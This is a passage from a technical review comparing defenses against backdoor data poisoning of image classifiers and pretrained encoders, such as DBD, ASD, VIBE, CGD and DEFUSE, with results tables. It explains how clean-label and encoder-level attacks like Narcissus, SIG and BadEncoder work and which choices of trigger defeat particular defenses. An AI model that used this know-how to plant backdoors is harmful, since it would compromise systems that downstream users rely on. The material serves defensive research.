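| Pretraining and poisoning rate | No defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 34.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| MoCo v3, 1% | 51.2 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
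| BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

PatchSearch lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. It gave higher accuracy than distillation on 25 percent clean data (49.4 against 44.6 percent) and a similar attack success rate (1.0 against 0.8 percent).

PatchSearch works best when the encoder has learned the backdoor well. With MoCo v2, the attack was too weak for PatchSearch to detect, so Tejankar and colleagues filtered the data with a more vulnerable MoCo v3 encoder and then trained MoCo v2 on what remained. A defender can do the same, because the encoder used for the search doesn't have to be the one deployed.

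PatchSearch assumes the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the pictures, so it has no small region to cut out when the trigger is a ripple like CTRL's or an overlay like Blend's. It would probably also miss many dirty-label patches, even small ones. If the encoder groups triggered pictures with their true classes, pasting the patch onto another picture won't move that picture to a new cluster, and the poison score stays low. DBD can handle that case by using the false labels, so the two methods might complement each other.

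### Changing the pretraining

i-CutMix prevents much of the backdoor from forming and doesn't require the defender to find any poison. It also raised clean accuracy by about five points with both versions of MoCo, though by much less with BYOL.

Covering the trigger doesn't by itself explain i-CutMix's effect. In a test with one target class, pasting black boxes onto the pictures left the attack success rate at 26.9 percent, compared with 28.5 percent without any pasting, while full i-CutMix lowered it to 5.4 percent. Tejankar and colleagues think that pasting pieces of other pictures forces the encoder to use the whole image instead of one small region. If so, i-CutMix should help less against a trigger that covers the whole image.

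Adding random noise to the training pictures is a possible defense against such triggers. Li and colleagues found that CTRL still worked well with noise of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. At 25 levels, the ASR dropped to 16 percent, not far above chance, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points. But the defender doesn't know how strong the trigger is, and an attacker who expects the noise can make the trigger somewhat stronger.

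## Clean-label attacks

In a clean-label attack with "airplane" as the target, every training picture with the trigger shows an airplane and has the correct label. The dataset therefore has no false labels for the network to learn the backdoor from or for a high loss to expose, so two premises of the defenses that withhold labels fail.

Removing the labels doesn't disturb a clean-label attack either, because the trigger still appears on only one class of pictures. CTRL and other attacks on self-supervised learning also put the trigger on a single class to teach an encoder to recognize it. CTRL put its trigger on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, while the usual clean-label test by Huang and colleagues has 1,250. When DBD pretrains its encoder without labels, it therefore trains on the kind of data an attacker would choose to poison the encoder.

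| Step of the defense | Triggered dog labeled "airplane" | Triggered airplane labeled "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without labels | The trigger appears on many classes | The trigger appears only on airplanes |
| Ranking labels by loss | The label doesn't fit, so the loss is high | The label fits, so the loss can be low |
| Guessing the missing label | "Dog" weakens the link to the target | "Airplane" strengthens the link to the target |

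The cases in the right-hand column don't always produce a backdoor. If cropping and the other random changes usually destroy the trigger, the encoder has little chance to learn it. The outcome also depends on what else the attacker does to the pictures.

### How attackers poison with correct labels

Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack makes the airplane hard to recognise before adding a patch. The attacker either uses a generative network to blend in features of another class or adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels calculated to mislead a trained classifier.

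Barni, Kallas and Tondi introduced SIG in 2019. It overlays the pictures with a sinusoidal pattern of smooth light and dark stripes and doesn't distort them in any other way. The pictured object stays recognisable, so the attacker usually has to poison much of the class. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested an ordinary patch and a faint overlay on CIFAR-10. These triggers exceeded a 90 percent ASR when 70 percent of the target class contained them, and accuracy on that class fell from 94 to around 85 percent.

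Two other attacks keep the trigger out of the training set by using correctly labeled pictures that have the same effect as falsely labeled ones. The hidden-trigger attack slightly alters an airplane picture so that a network gives it nearly the same features as a dog picture with the trigger. Sleeper Agent, a gradient-matching attack, alters the airplane picture so that training on it moves the network's weights in the same direction as training on a triggered dog picture labeled "airplane".

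This could make them easier for DBD to stop than SIG. If the alteration also fools the defender's encoder, the picture looks like a dog mislabeled as an airplane and gets a high loss. Otherwise, it is just another airplane. The argument is weaker for an alteration that takes effect only during fine-tuning. Neither attack was in the main tests of DBD or ASD. The nearest evidence is a test of VIBE by Sabolić and colleagues against Witches' Brew, which also matches gradients but aims to make the network misclassify one particular test picture. VIBE reduced the attack's success rate from 50 percent to zero.

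Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus attack uses a faint trigger, spread over the whole picture, that makes a classifier more confident that pictures of the target class belong to that class. The trigger in effect consists of features of the class, so the network has much less to learn than in the other attacks, where it has to learn to associate an arbitrary pattern with the target class.

Narcissus reached an attack success rate of 97.4 percent with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 0.05 percent of the training set. With the same number of images, the label-consistent attack reached 3.2 percent and BadNets with false labels reached 88.1 percent. The attacker needs images of the target class and some related public images, but none of the victim's other training data. The trigger was three times as strong at test time as in training.

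### DBD and the label-consistent attack

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 at two poisoning rates and two distortion limits, which are given in brightness levels out of 255. Each of the last two columns shows two percentages, the first without a defense and the second with DBD.

| Largest distortion | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.6% | 95.34 / 91.88 | 92.20 / 0.46 |
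| 16 | 2.5% | 94.90 / 89.67 | 99.33 / 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.6% | 94.94 / 90.04 | 97.69 / 0.15 |
| 32 | 2.5% | 94.82 / 91.45 | 99.19 / 0.34 |

The ASR stayed below half a percent every time, although ranking pictures by loss detected the poison poorly. Poisoned pictures made up 43 percent of the 375 highest-loss pictures in the target class but only 33 percent of the top 2,250, not much above the 25 percent in the whole class. About 520 of the 1,250 poisoned pictures ranked below the top 2,250. Yet the trusted half of the dataset included only 13 poisoned pictures, while a random half would have included about 625.

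The two counts are compatible because DBD selects its trusted half from the whole dataset rather than from each class. Huang and colleagues chose class 3 as the target, which is cats in CIFAR-10 and usually the hardest class to classify. A poisoned cat image can fit its label better than many clean cat images and still rank below most images of ships and trucks. The choice of target may therefore explain some of DBD's success here, since more of the poisoned images would probably have kept their labels with an easier class.

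The lowest attack success rate, 0.01 percent, is also suspiciously low. A classifier with 89.67 percent accuracy and evenly spread errors would mistake about 1.1 percent of other pictures for cats, a hundred times the measured rate. The defended network must have predicted "cat" far less often than that, either for all non-cat pictures or for those with the trigger.

The network might avoid "cat" in general because the trusted half contained few labeled cats. Clean accuracy fell by 5.2 points in this test, and if the whole loss came from one class out of ten, accuracy on that class would drop by 52 points. Alternatively, the network might have learned that the trigger means "not a cat", because it guessed other classes for the distorted cats in the suspect pool. Accuracy on cats would help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Zeng and colleagues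 recommend reporting accuracy on the target class in every test of a clean-label attack.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues froze the label-free encoder and trained a head on all the labels, which are correct in this attack. The ASR was 5.4 percent, compared with 98.5 percent when they gave DBD a supervised encoder, so the label-free encoder had learned little of the trigger. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch, which cropping often removes or distorts. In Li and colleagues' earlier tests of SimCLR, a somewhat larger patch in a fixed corner of pictures from one class also did no better than chance. The low ASR in the table is good evidence about small patches, but much weaker evidence about triggers that survive the random changes.

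Gao and colleagues repeated the test on three datasets, again with class 3 as the target. DBD's ASR was 0.1 percent on CIFAR-10, 0.3 percent on GTSRB and zero on the ImageNet subset. ASD's was 0.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and zero on the other two. The ImageNet results are weaker evidence than the others because the attack's ASR there was only 42.8 percent without a defense.

ASD's resistance depends on enlarging the trusted pool slowly. When Gao and colleagues sped up the first stage, many poisoned pictures entered the pool and the defense failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack. They credit the later ranking of the whole dataset with keeping out poisoned pictures from the target class. This is plausible for distorted pictures, since they are ranked against easy pictures from every other class.

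### Pictures that scatter and pictures that group

Huang and colleagues think DBD succeeds because the attack's distortions scatter the poisoned pictures among other classes in the feature space. On their account, the head receives cat pictures whose features resemble those of dogs or frogs, so the correct label fits badly, as a false label would.

This explanation may not apply to SIG, which has no distortion that would scatter the pictures. The stripes are the same in every poisoned airplane picture and cover all of it, so most crops contain some of them. An encoder could easily learn them as a feature of airplanes.

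Published results conflict on whether DBD stops SIG. *Training with More Confidence* (2022), a paper on another training-time defense, reports that it does. Two 2025 papers, one by Sabolić and colleagues and one on CLIP-guided defense, report that it does not. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each defense. CLBA is a clean-label attack from 2024. A dash means the paper has no such test.

| Defense | Source of the result | Label-consistent | SIG | CLBA |
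|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | *Training with More Confidence* | 1.9% | 1.5% | – |
| DBD | Sabolić and colleagues | 0.0% | 100% | 87.6% |
| DBD | *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* | 98.3% | 97.5% | – |
| ASD | Sabolić and colleagues | 0.9% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| ASD | *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* | 9.8% | 99.5% | – |

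The two failures against SIG deserve more weight than the one success because two groups found them independently and we would expect them given the missing distortion. The failures also barely showed in clean accuracy, which was 91.6 percent in one test and 89.2 percent in the other. Nobody has explained the 1.5 percent result in the 2022 test.

The amount of poison may explain some of the other conflicts. The CLIP-guided tests appear to have poisoned half the target class, or 2,500 pictures, twice as many as the other 2025 tests. When half the airplanes have stripes, ASD will probably admit some of them in its first stage, which picks the best-fitting pictures in each class. The CLIP-guided tests also used a different target class, airplanes (class 0), whereas Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used cats. DBD's higher ASR against the label-consistent attack would make sense if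 airplanes enter the trusted half more easily than cats, but no one has tested this by varying the target class.

The size of the trigger could also matter. With the larger, four-corner trigger in the 2024 feature plot, the label-consistent pictures clustered away from the clean data. A head could easily fit their label, so DBD would treat that label as reliable. DBD therefore works only if the poisoned pictures scatter, and a trigger strong enough to hold them together should defeat it.

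In another experiment that fits this account, Sabolić and colleagues put BadNets and the label-consistent attack into the same copy of CIFAR-10. DBD had stopped each attack in earlier tests, but here BadNets succeeded 99.7 percent of the time and the label-consistent attack 99.8 percent. The researchers attribute the failure to how DBD filters the data. The large label-consistent trigger may also have trained the encoder to detect corner patches, which would help BadNets too. But clean accuracy was only 79.1 percent, so the training may have gone wrong in other ways.

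CTRL provides evidence that clean-label poison can work against pretraining and that attacks on pretraining can work as clean-label poison. It was designed for self-supervised learning, but in the CLIP-guided paper's tests it also reached an attack success rate of 95.9 percent in ordinary training with labels. DBD lowered this to 57.8 percent, while ASD lowered it only to 89.3 percent, even though ASD has no self-supervised pretraining. The CLIP-guided paper argues that relying less on labels doesn't keep a model from learning a trigger when the labels are unaltered.

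Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which looks for samples that a network learns unusually fast, did much better in the same tests, with an ASR of 0.4 percent against SIG and 2.4 percent against CTRL. ABL can detect correctly labeled poison as long as the network learns the trigger quickly. But it failed against CLBA in Sabolić and colleagues' tests, with an ASR of 93.4 percent.

### VIBE's outlier filter

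VIBE estimates a true label for every picture, which doesn't help when the given label is already true. For an airplane picture containing the trigger, the best estimate is "airplane", and the classifier then trains on the trigger paired with that label. Sabolić and colleagues therefore added a filter that runs after pretraining and before the main training.

1. The filter links every picture to its 50 nearest neighbors in the encoder's feature space.
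2. It divides this network of links into communities, one more than the number of classes.
3. It computes the average distance between each community and the others.
4. If the most distant community lies beyond a fixed threshold, it deletes all the pictures in it.

The filter is based on the idea that a clean-label attacker has to change pictures a lot for the attack to work, and that these changes move the pictures away from all the clean ones. It also needs the poisoned pictures to lie together, which is when DBD is weakest. The next table gives VIBE's results in percent on CIFAR-10, first without the filter and then with it.

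| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.5 / 94.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Label-consistent | 94.6 / 94.3 | 14.0 / 6.0 |
| SIG | 94.2 / 92.7 | 45.0 / 14.7 |
| CLBA | 94.6 / 94.1 | 89.3 / 14.1 |

Without the filter, VIBE gave no protection against CLBA, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 80 percent in ordinary training. With the filter, VIBE had the lowest average ASR across the three clean-label attacks, at 11.6 percent. The next best method, a 2023 defense called CBD, averaged 21.2 percent.

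The remaining 6 percent under the label-consistent attack is puzzling, because in a separate detection test VIBE and its filter found nearly all the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of the clean ones. The encoder may be the cause, because it trains on the full poisoned dataset before the filter runs, and deleting the pictures afterward doesn't remove what it learned from them. Pretraining a second encoder on the filtered data, as PatchSearch does, might help, but it would require another long training run. Sabolić and colleagues don't report trying this.

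The result hardly changes with the filter's threshold, but this was tested only under BadNets, where the filter deletes nothing. The test therefore doesn't show how carefully a defender has to set the threshold for a clean-label attack. The filter also removes at most one community, so it would probably miss part of the poison if two clean-label attacks formed separate groups.

The main comparison in the VIBE paper lists these results for the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10.

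| Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| DBD | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| ASD | 93.1% | 0.9% |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 94.0% | 16.6% |
| VIBE, simpler labeling model | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| VIBE, full labeling model | 93.0% | 6.0% |

The DBD figures match those of Huang and colleagues to one decimal place, in both accuracy and ASR, and the ASD figures match those of Gao and colleagues, so both sets are probably the published results rather than new runs. Huang and colleagues used one small patch, while VIBE faced a three-by-three-pixel pattern in every corner, so the table doesn't establish that DBD would do better than VIBE against the same attack. The result for Victim and Beneficiary is much worse than the roughly 1 percent that Zhu and colleagues reported for their own method.

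Sabolić and colleagues found that VIBE with the full labeling model held the success rates of BadNets, Blend and WaNet to 0.7 percent or less on CIFAR-10, while the clean-label attacks SIG and CLBA succeeded about 14 percent of the time even after filtering. These results cast doubt on their claim, made in a footnote, that attacks with unchanged labels are much easier to stop. The claim is reasonable for the label-consistent attack against defenses such as ASD, but it doesn't extend to stronger clean-label attacks.

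### Poison that stays within its class

DBD works best when the poisoned pictures scatter, and VIBE's filter works when they form a distant group. Pictures poisoned by Narcissus may do neither, because its trigger makes a bird look more like a bird to a network. A poisoned bird therefore probably stays among the other birds, with a label that fits at least as well as theirs.

The filter would have particular trouble detecting so few poisoned pictures. If the attacker poisons 25 pictures of birds, each has at most 24 poisoned neighbors. The filter links each picture to 50 others, so at least 26 of those are clean, and the poisoned pictures can hardly form a community of their own.

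Pretraining is probably not the main danger at this poisoning rate. In Saha and colleagues' tests, a patch on 0.05 percent of the pictures had almost no effect on the encoder. The Narcissus trigger could be more effective than a patch, though, because it is made from the features of a class. The random changes used in pretraining are meant to preserve those features, so they may preserve the trigger too.

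Fine-tuning seems riskier, since DBD would probably treat the poisoned bird images as birds whether it kept their labels or guessed them. Shejwalkar and colleagues planted a backdoor through MixMatch with only 100 unlabeled pictures of the target class.

A search found no tests of DBD, ASD or VIBE against Narcissus, so these expectations remain untested. Zeng and colleagues did test ABL against it. With 25 poisoned pictures, ABL isolated 500 pictures, none of them poisoned, and the ASR after the defense was 98.5 percent. With 250, ABL isolated three of the poisoned pictures and the ASR was 100 percent. They conclude that the poisoned pictures have about the same loss as clean ones, which is a problem for any defense that sorts pictures by loss.

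A detector that needs no labels and looks for unusually fine patterns recognised every picture with the original trigger. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the trigger to smooth patterns, the detector found only 59 percent of the triggered pictures. The smooth trigger required poisoning more of the training set, 0.8 percent, and reached an attack success rate of 90.3 percent.

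## Frozen pretrained encoders with a linear classifier

DBD and VIBE learn their features from images that the attacker may have poisoned, which attacks such as CTRL exploit. A defender can avoid this by downloading an encoder that someone else trained on other data, freezing its weights, and training only a linear classifier on its features. This method, called linear probing, is the simplest form of decoupling because the untrusted dataset affects only the last layer.

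### What freezing prevents

In ordinary training, a network can learn to detect almost any trigger that predicts the target label, while training a linear classifier on a frozen encoder only changes the weights on features the encoder already computes. If a patch doesn't change those features, a photo of a dog gets the same scores with or without the patch, no matter how many poisoned examples are in the training set.

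But the head can still put a large weight on any faint trace of the trigger in the features. False labels also enlarge the target class, which can bias the head toward the target label for every picture, even those without the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how much freezing raises the attacker's costs in a simplified model. It has two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker adds a trigger to a share π of one class and gives those points the other class's label. Let S be the distance from the center of each class to the midpoint between them, and A the distance the trigger moves a point, both measured against the ordinary spread within a class. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes and π is small, the attack success rate (ASR) against a linear classifier is about

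Φ( −S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · e/(e + 2) ), with e = πA²,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With S = 2, the classifier is 97.7 percent accurate on clean data, and a 90 percent ASR requires e to be about 5.4. The trigger must then move a point by roughly 10 times the ordinary spread if the attacker poisons 5 percent of the class, and by roughly 100 times if the attacker poisons 0.05 percent.

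If the model can also learn one new feature, the attack's success depends on πA⁴ instead of πA². An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points then needs a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times. Seddik and Seddik also found that frozen features required a stronger trigger than learned features at every poisoning rate in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets.

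Freezing makes the backdoor harder to plant but doesn't rule it out. Both kinds of model have the same highest possible ASR, which is 99.4 percent when S = 2. A shift of ten times the ordinary spread may also be tiny in absolute terms if the trigger moves a feature that hardly varies among clean pictures. The frozen networks in these experiments kept roughly the features they started with, so the results don't show how much a given trigger changes a well-trained encoder's features.

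### Tests on a frozen DINOv2 encoder

Sabolić and colleagues tested linear probing in 2025 with DINOv2, a large public encoder that Meta trained on images without labels. Their plain linear classifier was logistic regression, trained on all the given labels. They poisoned 10 percent of the data in most attacks, 1 percent in two adaptive attacks and 2.5 percent in the label-consistent attack.

They compared it with DBD and VIBE on the same encoder. This version of VIBE fixes the prototype of each given label at the average features of the pictures with that label, and trains only the prototypes of the true classes. They also included a zero-shot classifier based on CLIP, which picks the class whose written description best fits the picture and so never uses the dataset's labels. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR, in percent.

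| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.1 / 6.7 | 60.6 / 57.7 | 78.8 / 3.7 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 94.2 / 0.4 | 74.1 / 0.4 | 69.0 / 0.1 |
| DBD | 99.3 / 3.0 | 90.7 / 3.8 | 81.6 / 1.0 |
| VIBE, simpler labeling model | 99.3 / 0.1 | 92.3 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 0.0 |
| VIBE, full labeling model | 99.3 / 0.2 | 91.6 / 0.6 | 81.3 / 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, logistic regression on DINOv2 features did about as well against backdoors as the frozen encoder that Huang and colleagues pretrained on the poisoned pictures, and it was far more accurate. The attack success rate was 17.8 percent for Blend and 15.5 percent for Adaptive-Blend, but 5.2 percent or less for the other five attacks. DINOv2's features evidently capture a faint overlay across the whole picture better than a small patch or a warp.

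DBD's 3.0 percent comes almost entirely from Adaptive-Blend, which succeeded 20.5 percent of the time. That rate is still far below the 99.9 percent that Sabolić and colleagues measured when DBD pretrained its own encoder on the poisoned data.

The average ASR for logistic regression on ImageNet-1K is misleadingly low because it includes two versions of a universal attack, which spreads its false labels over many target classes. These versions poisoned only 2,000 and 8,000 of the 1.2 million images, and each had an ASR of 0.1 percent. The average for BadNets, Blend and WaNet alone is 6.1 percent.

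Sabolić and colleagues also froze a smaller encoder that they had pretrained on poisoned copies of ImageNet-1K. VIBE kept the ASR at 0.1 percent with this encoder too, and its accuracy was much higher than DBD's. A frozen encoder can therefore work even if it was pretrained on poisoned data, as long as it hasn't learned the trigger.

### Why logistic regression failed on CIFAR-100

Sabolić and colleagues attribute the weakness of logistic regression to its training on false labels, but that applies equally to all three datasets, so it doesn't explain why the results differ between them. The number of pictures per label may explain part of the difference, though they did not test this.

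CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class. If the attacker poisons 5,000 pictures from other classes, the target label appears on 5,500 pictures and each other label on about 450, a ratio of 12 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the same poisoning rate puts the target label on 10,000 pictures and each other label on about 4,400, a ratio of just over 2 to 1.

A head that separates the classes well should still predict correctly despite the skew, because about nine in ten pictures of each class have the right label. The skew matters when the head can't separate some of the classes. If it can only narrow a picture down to k equally likely classes, each gets a probability of about 0.9/k, while the target label gets about 0.1 because a tenth of every class has that label. The target label becomes the top prediction once k reaches about nine. On CIFAR-10 this requires confusion among all nine other classes,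 but on CIFAR-100 confusion among nine of the other 99 is enough.

The low clean accuracy supports this explanation. VIBE reached 92 percent accuracy with DINOv2's features, but logistic regression reached only about 61 percent. If most of its errors on ordinary pictures assigned the target label, it would have given many triggered pictures that label even without the trigger. The third column below gives the highest rate at which this could have happened, given the clean accuracy.

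| Attack on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Highest possible rate of target labels without the trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 63.6% | 36.8% | 66.6% |
| Blend | 63.0% | 37.4% | 66.3% |
| WaNet | 57.9% | 42.5% | 52.4% |
| Frequency | 57.9% | 42.5% | 45.6% |

A general bias toward the target label could account for nearly all of the ASR of the Frequency attack, which hides its trigger in the picture's wave patterns. It could account for only a little more than half of the ASR of BadNets and Blend, so the head must also have learned something about those triggers. Counting how often the head gives ordinary pictures the target label would show the size of the bias, but the published results include only overall accuracy.

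If the usual 10 percent poisoning rate applied to ImageNet-1K, skewed class counts can't be enough by themselves to raise the ASR, because the target label had about 110 times as many pictures as any other and the ASR stayed low. Skewed counts may do harm only when the head is also poorly trained, and the head has about 24 times as many pictures to learn from on ImageNet-1K. VIBE's class totals protect it from this problem on both datasets.

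### Using a public model to judge the labels

A public model can also help without supplying the final classifier's features. CGD, the method in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, first trains a network on all the poisoned data in the ordinary way, then calculates two losses for each picture's given label.

- CLIP's loss is high if the label doesn't fit the picture, as with a dog labeled "airplane".
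- The poisoned network's loss after five epochs is unusually low if a trigger makes the label easy to predict, even when the label is correct.

CGD thus combines the signals used by DBD and anti-backdoor learning (ABL), but takes each from a model suited to it. It treats a picture as triggered if CLIP's loss is in the highest tenth or the network's loss is in the lowest tenth. It treats a picture as clean if CLIP's loss is outside the highest fifth and the network's loss is outside the lowest fifth, which keeps about 70 percent of the data.

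The poisoned network then trains further to relearn the labels of the clean pictures, unlearn the labels of the triggered ones and move its predictions on the triggered ones toward CLIP's. This last part is essential against clean-label attacks, which still succeeded 93.8 percent of the time without it.

With all three parts, CGD reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 to zero for both the label-consistent attack and SIG, and to 0.1 percent for CTRL. DBD and ASD performed poorly against these clean-label attacks in the same tests. CGD also reduced the ASR to 0.5 percent for FLIP and zero for GCB, which are clean-image attacks that change only labels, not pictures. ABL failed completely against both because their training pictures contain no trigger that a network could learn quickly. DBD reduced the ASR to 1.6 percent for FLIP and 6.9 percent for GCB, as one would expect of a method that looks for labels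 that don't fit.

The FLIP test didn't include an attacker who chooses false labels that CLIP would score as plausible. CGD was tested against attackers who hid half of SIG's stripes or made them fainter, and against others who mixed two classes in one picture and labeled it as a third. The ASR in these tests was at most 2.4 percent.

CGD also depends on CLIP recognising the classes. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes, CLIP was only 13.4 percent accurate, barely better than guessing, and BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, kept an ASR of 100 percent. Blend and CTRL still fell to 0.1 and 8.6 percent because they could still be detected from the poisoned network's loss. CLIP doesn't have to be very accurate, however. The researchers added noise to its answers on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, until it was right only 7.5 percent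 of the time, or 15 times as often as chance, and the ASR stayed at 5 percent or less.

Older repair methods that need verified clean pictures can use the data CGD selects instead. Three of four such methods left a lower average ASR with CGD's selection than with a genuinely clean 5 percent of the training set, probably because the selection is much larger. The average fell from 55.0 to 8.1 percent for one of the three, and rose from 17.3 to 23.3 percent for the fourth method.

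### Poison made for a known encoder

A defender who downloads a public encoder loses the protection of a new random initialization, which Huang and colleagues credited for DBD's success against their adaptive trigger. The attacker can download the same encoder, test thousands of triggers and choose one that shifts the features far relative to their usual spread.

The attacker can also aim for a feature collision. Suppose b is a picture of an airplane, z is the list of features the attacker wants it to have, and f is the encoder. The attacker looks for a new picture x that minimises

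‖f(x) − z‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term gives x the chosen features, and the second keeps it looking like the airplane. A person checking the data sees a correctly labeled airplane, but the head receives the features z with the label "airplane". If z comes from a particular dog picture, the head may learn to misclassify that picture. If z comes from a dog with a trigger, this is the hidden-trigger attack described earlier. The collision also lasts when the encoder is frozen, because training can't move the features apart.

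Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested how far poison can push a linear head when the encoder itself is trustworthy. Their attacker knows the encoder, the training data and the training procedure, and wants to lower accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. The main attack first chooses a bad head, with weights ŵ, and then searches for poison that satisfies

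∇L(clean data; ŵ) + ∇L(poison; ŵ) = 0.

At that point, the gradients from the clean and poisoned data cancel, so training that reaches ŵ stays there. A deep network might still end up elsewhere. A linear head's simplicity makes it hard to backdoor, but also makes the result of its training easy to predict. With cross-entropy loss, every local minimum is also a global one, so training is practically guaranteed to end at ŵ.

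With 3 percent poison, accuracy fell by 29.5 points when the linear classifier was trained on the pretraining dataset and by 39.4 points when it was trained on a different one. But the poisoned pictures were meaningless patterns that any inspector would reject. When Lu and colleagues required them to resemble ordinary pictures, accuracy fell by only 2.5 and 4.4 points. A version of the attack that first finds harmful features and then converts them into pictures lowered accuracy somewhat more.

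This suggests that having to look normal seriously constrains an attacker who wants to ruin the whole head. A backdoor requires less, because the head only has to respond to one direction in the features. Lu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Shafahi and colleagues on the narrower aim of misclassifying chosen test pictures, but didn't test backdoors themselves. Sabolić and colleagues tuned their adaptive trigger against the encoder VIBE pretrains, so that test doesn't show how VIBE would do against a trigger made for DINOv2.

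### Backdoors supplied with the encoder

A defender who uses a frozen encoder also has to trust whoever supplied it, instead of trusting the dataset. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attacker who alters a pretrained encoder so that pictures containing a trigger get features like those of a chosen class. Classifiers that other people build on the encoder for different tasks inherit the backdoor but remain accurate on ordinary pictures. The attack worked on OpenAI's CLIP and on an encoder that Google had pretrained on ImageNet.

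Training the head on clean, correctly labeled data doesn't help if the encoder already has a backdoor, and freezing the encoder preserves the backdoor exactly as the attacker made it. Even an honest supplier may have pretrained the encoder on poisoned pictures. Sabolić and colleagues advise using encoders from trusted providers or ones pretrained with methods that resist poisoning. Two papers from 2026 instead propose ways to check the encoder's output.

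*DEFUSE* checks whether an encoder's features still describe the picture they came from. The defender trains part of an image generator (Stable Diffusion XL in the main tests) to turn the suspect encoder's features back into pictures. An ordinary dog picture comes back as some dog. If the attacker's target is "banana", a dog picture with the trigger may come back as a banana or as something meaningless. DEFUSE compares the original with the reconstruction using a second encoder, DINOv2, and flags the picture if their similarity is too low. Comparing pixels works less well because features don't record exactly where everything was.

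DEFUSE outperformed four earlier detectors against all seven attacks in the main tests. Against BadEncoder, it flagged 93.4 percent of triggered pictures, and 84.3 percent of the pictures it flagged were triggered. The 84.3 percent figure depends on how common triggered pictures are. If the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, as the scores of the failed detectors imply, DEFUSE flagged about 17 percent of the clean ones. At the same error rates, if only 1 percent of pictures were triggered, about 19 in 20 flagged pictures would be clean.

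In a separate test with 1 percent of the data poisoned, the defender could remove at most a tenth of the data. DEFUSE worked against only one attack, which targeted picture-caption encoders. DEFUSE can also repair a picture by partly regenerating it, which cut that attack's ASR from 95.2 to 8.0 percent. But the encoder then recognised only 22 percent of the triggered pictures, compared with 62.9 percent of ordinary ones.

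*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder directly with other encoders. The name comes from the hypothesis that large encoders come to represent the world in similar ways, even when trained separately. If so, pictures that have similar representations in one encoder should mostly have similar representations in the others, and a backdoor should disrupt this pattern.

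The defender passes each clean training picture through the suspect encoder and two trusted ones, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. A scoring network learns to give a low score, or energy, when all the features come from the same picture and a high one when the suspect encoder's features come from a different picture. At test time, a high energy warns that the features may have been manipulated. Another network learns to remove noise from the suspect encoder's features, using the trusted features as a guide, and can replace manipulated features with ones that fit the picture.

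Across seven attacks on an encoder trained with ImageNet-1K, this repair cut the average ASR from 99.2 to 3.4 percent. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.6 to 66.5 percent. Clean accuracy was 77.5 percent, slightly higher than without the defense. Most of the remaining ASR came from the noisy-alignment attack of 2025, which still succeeded 18.2 percent of the time.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also prove that, for an ideal scoring network, the average gap in energy between mismatched and matched features is at least as large as the information the encoders share. The proof covers mismatches made by pairing pictures at random. An attacker could instead look for features that keep the energy low, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be detected.

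The defense can also fail if an attacker compromises the trusted encoders. In a test with four encoders, the attack success rate stayed at zero when the attacker compromised any one except SigLIP2, but compromising SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7 percent. Compromising both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised it to 70.3 percent.

Both checks require an encoder that the defender trusts, such as DINOv2. A defender who only needs a classifier could more simply fit the linear head to that encoder. The checks are more useful to someone who has to keep a particular encoder, for instance because other software depends on its features. Neither check examines labels, so both miss a trigger that the head learned from false labels if the encoder is clean. In that case, the encoder's features for a dog image containing the trigger still describe a dog.

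## Results when all methods face the same attacks

Researchers usually test these defenses against different attacks and with different settings, so scores are hard to compare across papers. In the 2025 paper that introduced VIBE, Sabolić and colleagues tested it and five earlier defenses against the same set of attacks. They used ResNet-18 networks and a poisoning rate of 10 percent, except for Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, where the rate was 1 percent. These two attacks make poisoned pictures harder to tell from clean ones. The table gives the ASR in percent for the dirty-label attacks. It leaves out the 2023 defense CBD, which stopped only BadNets on CIFAR-10 and no attacks on CIFAR-100.

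| Dataset and attack | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD | Victim and Beneficiary | VIBE, simpler | VIBE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 98.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
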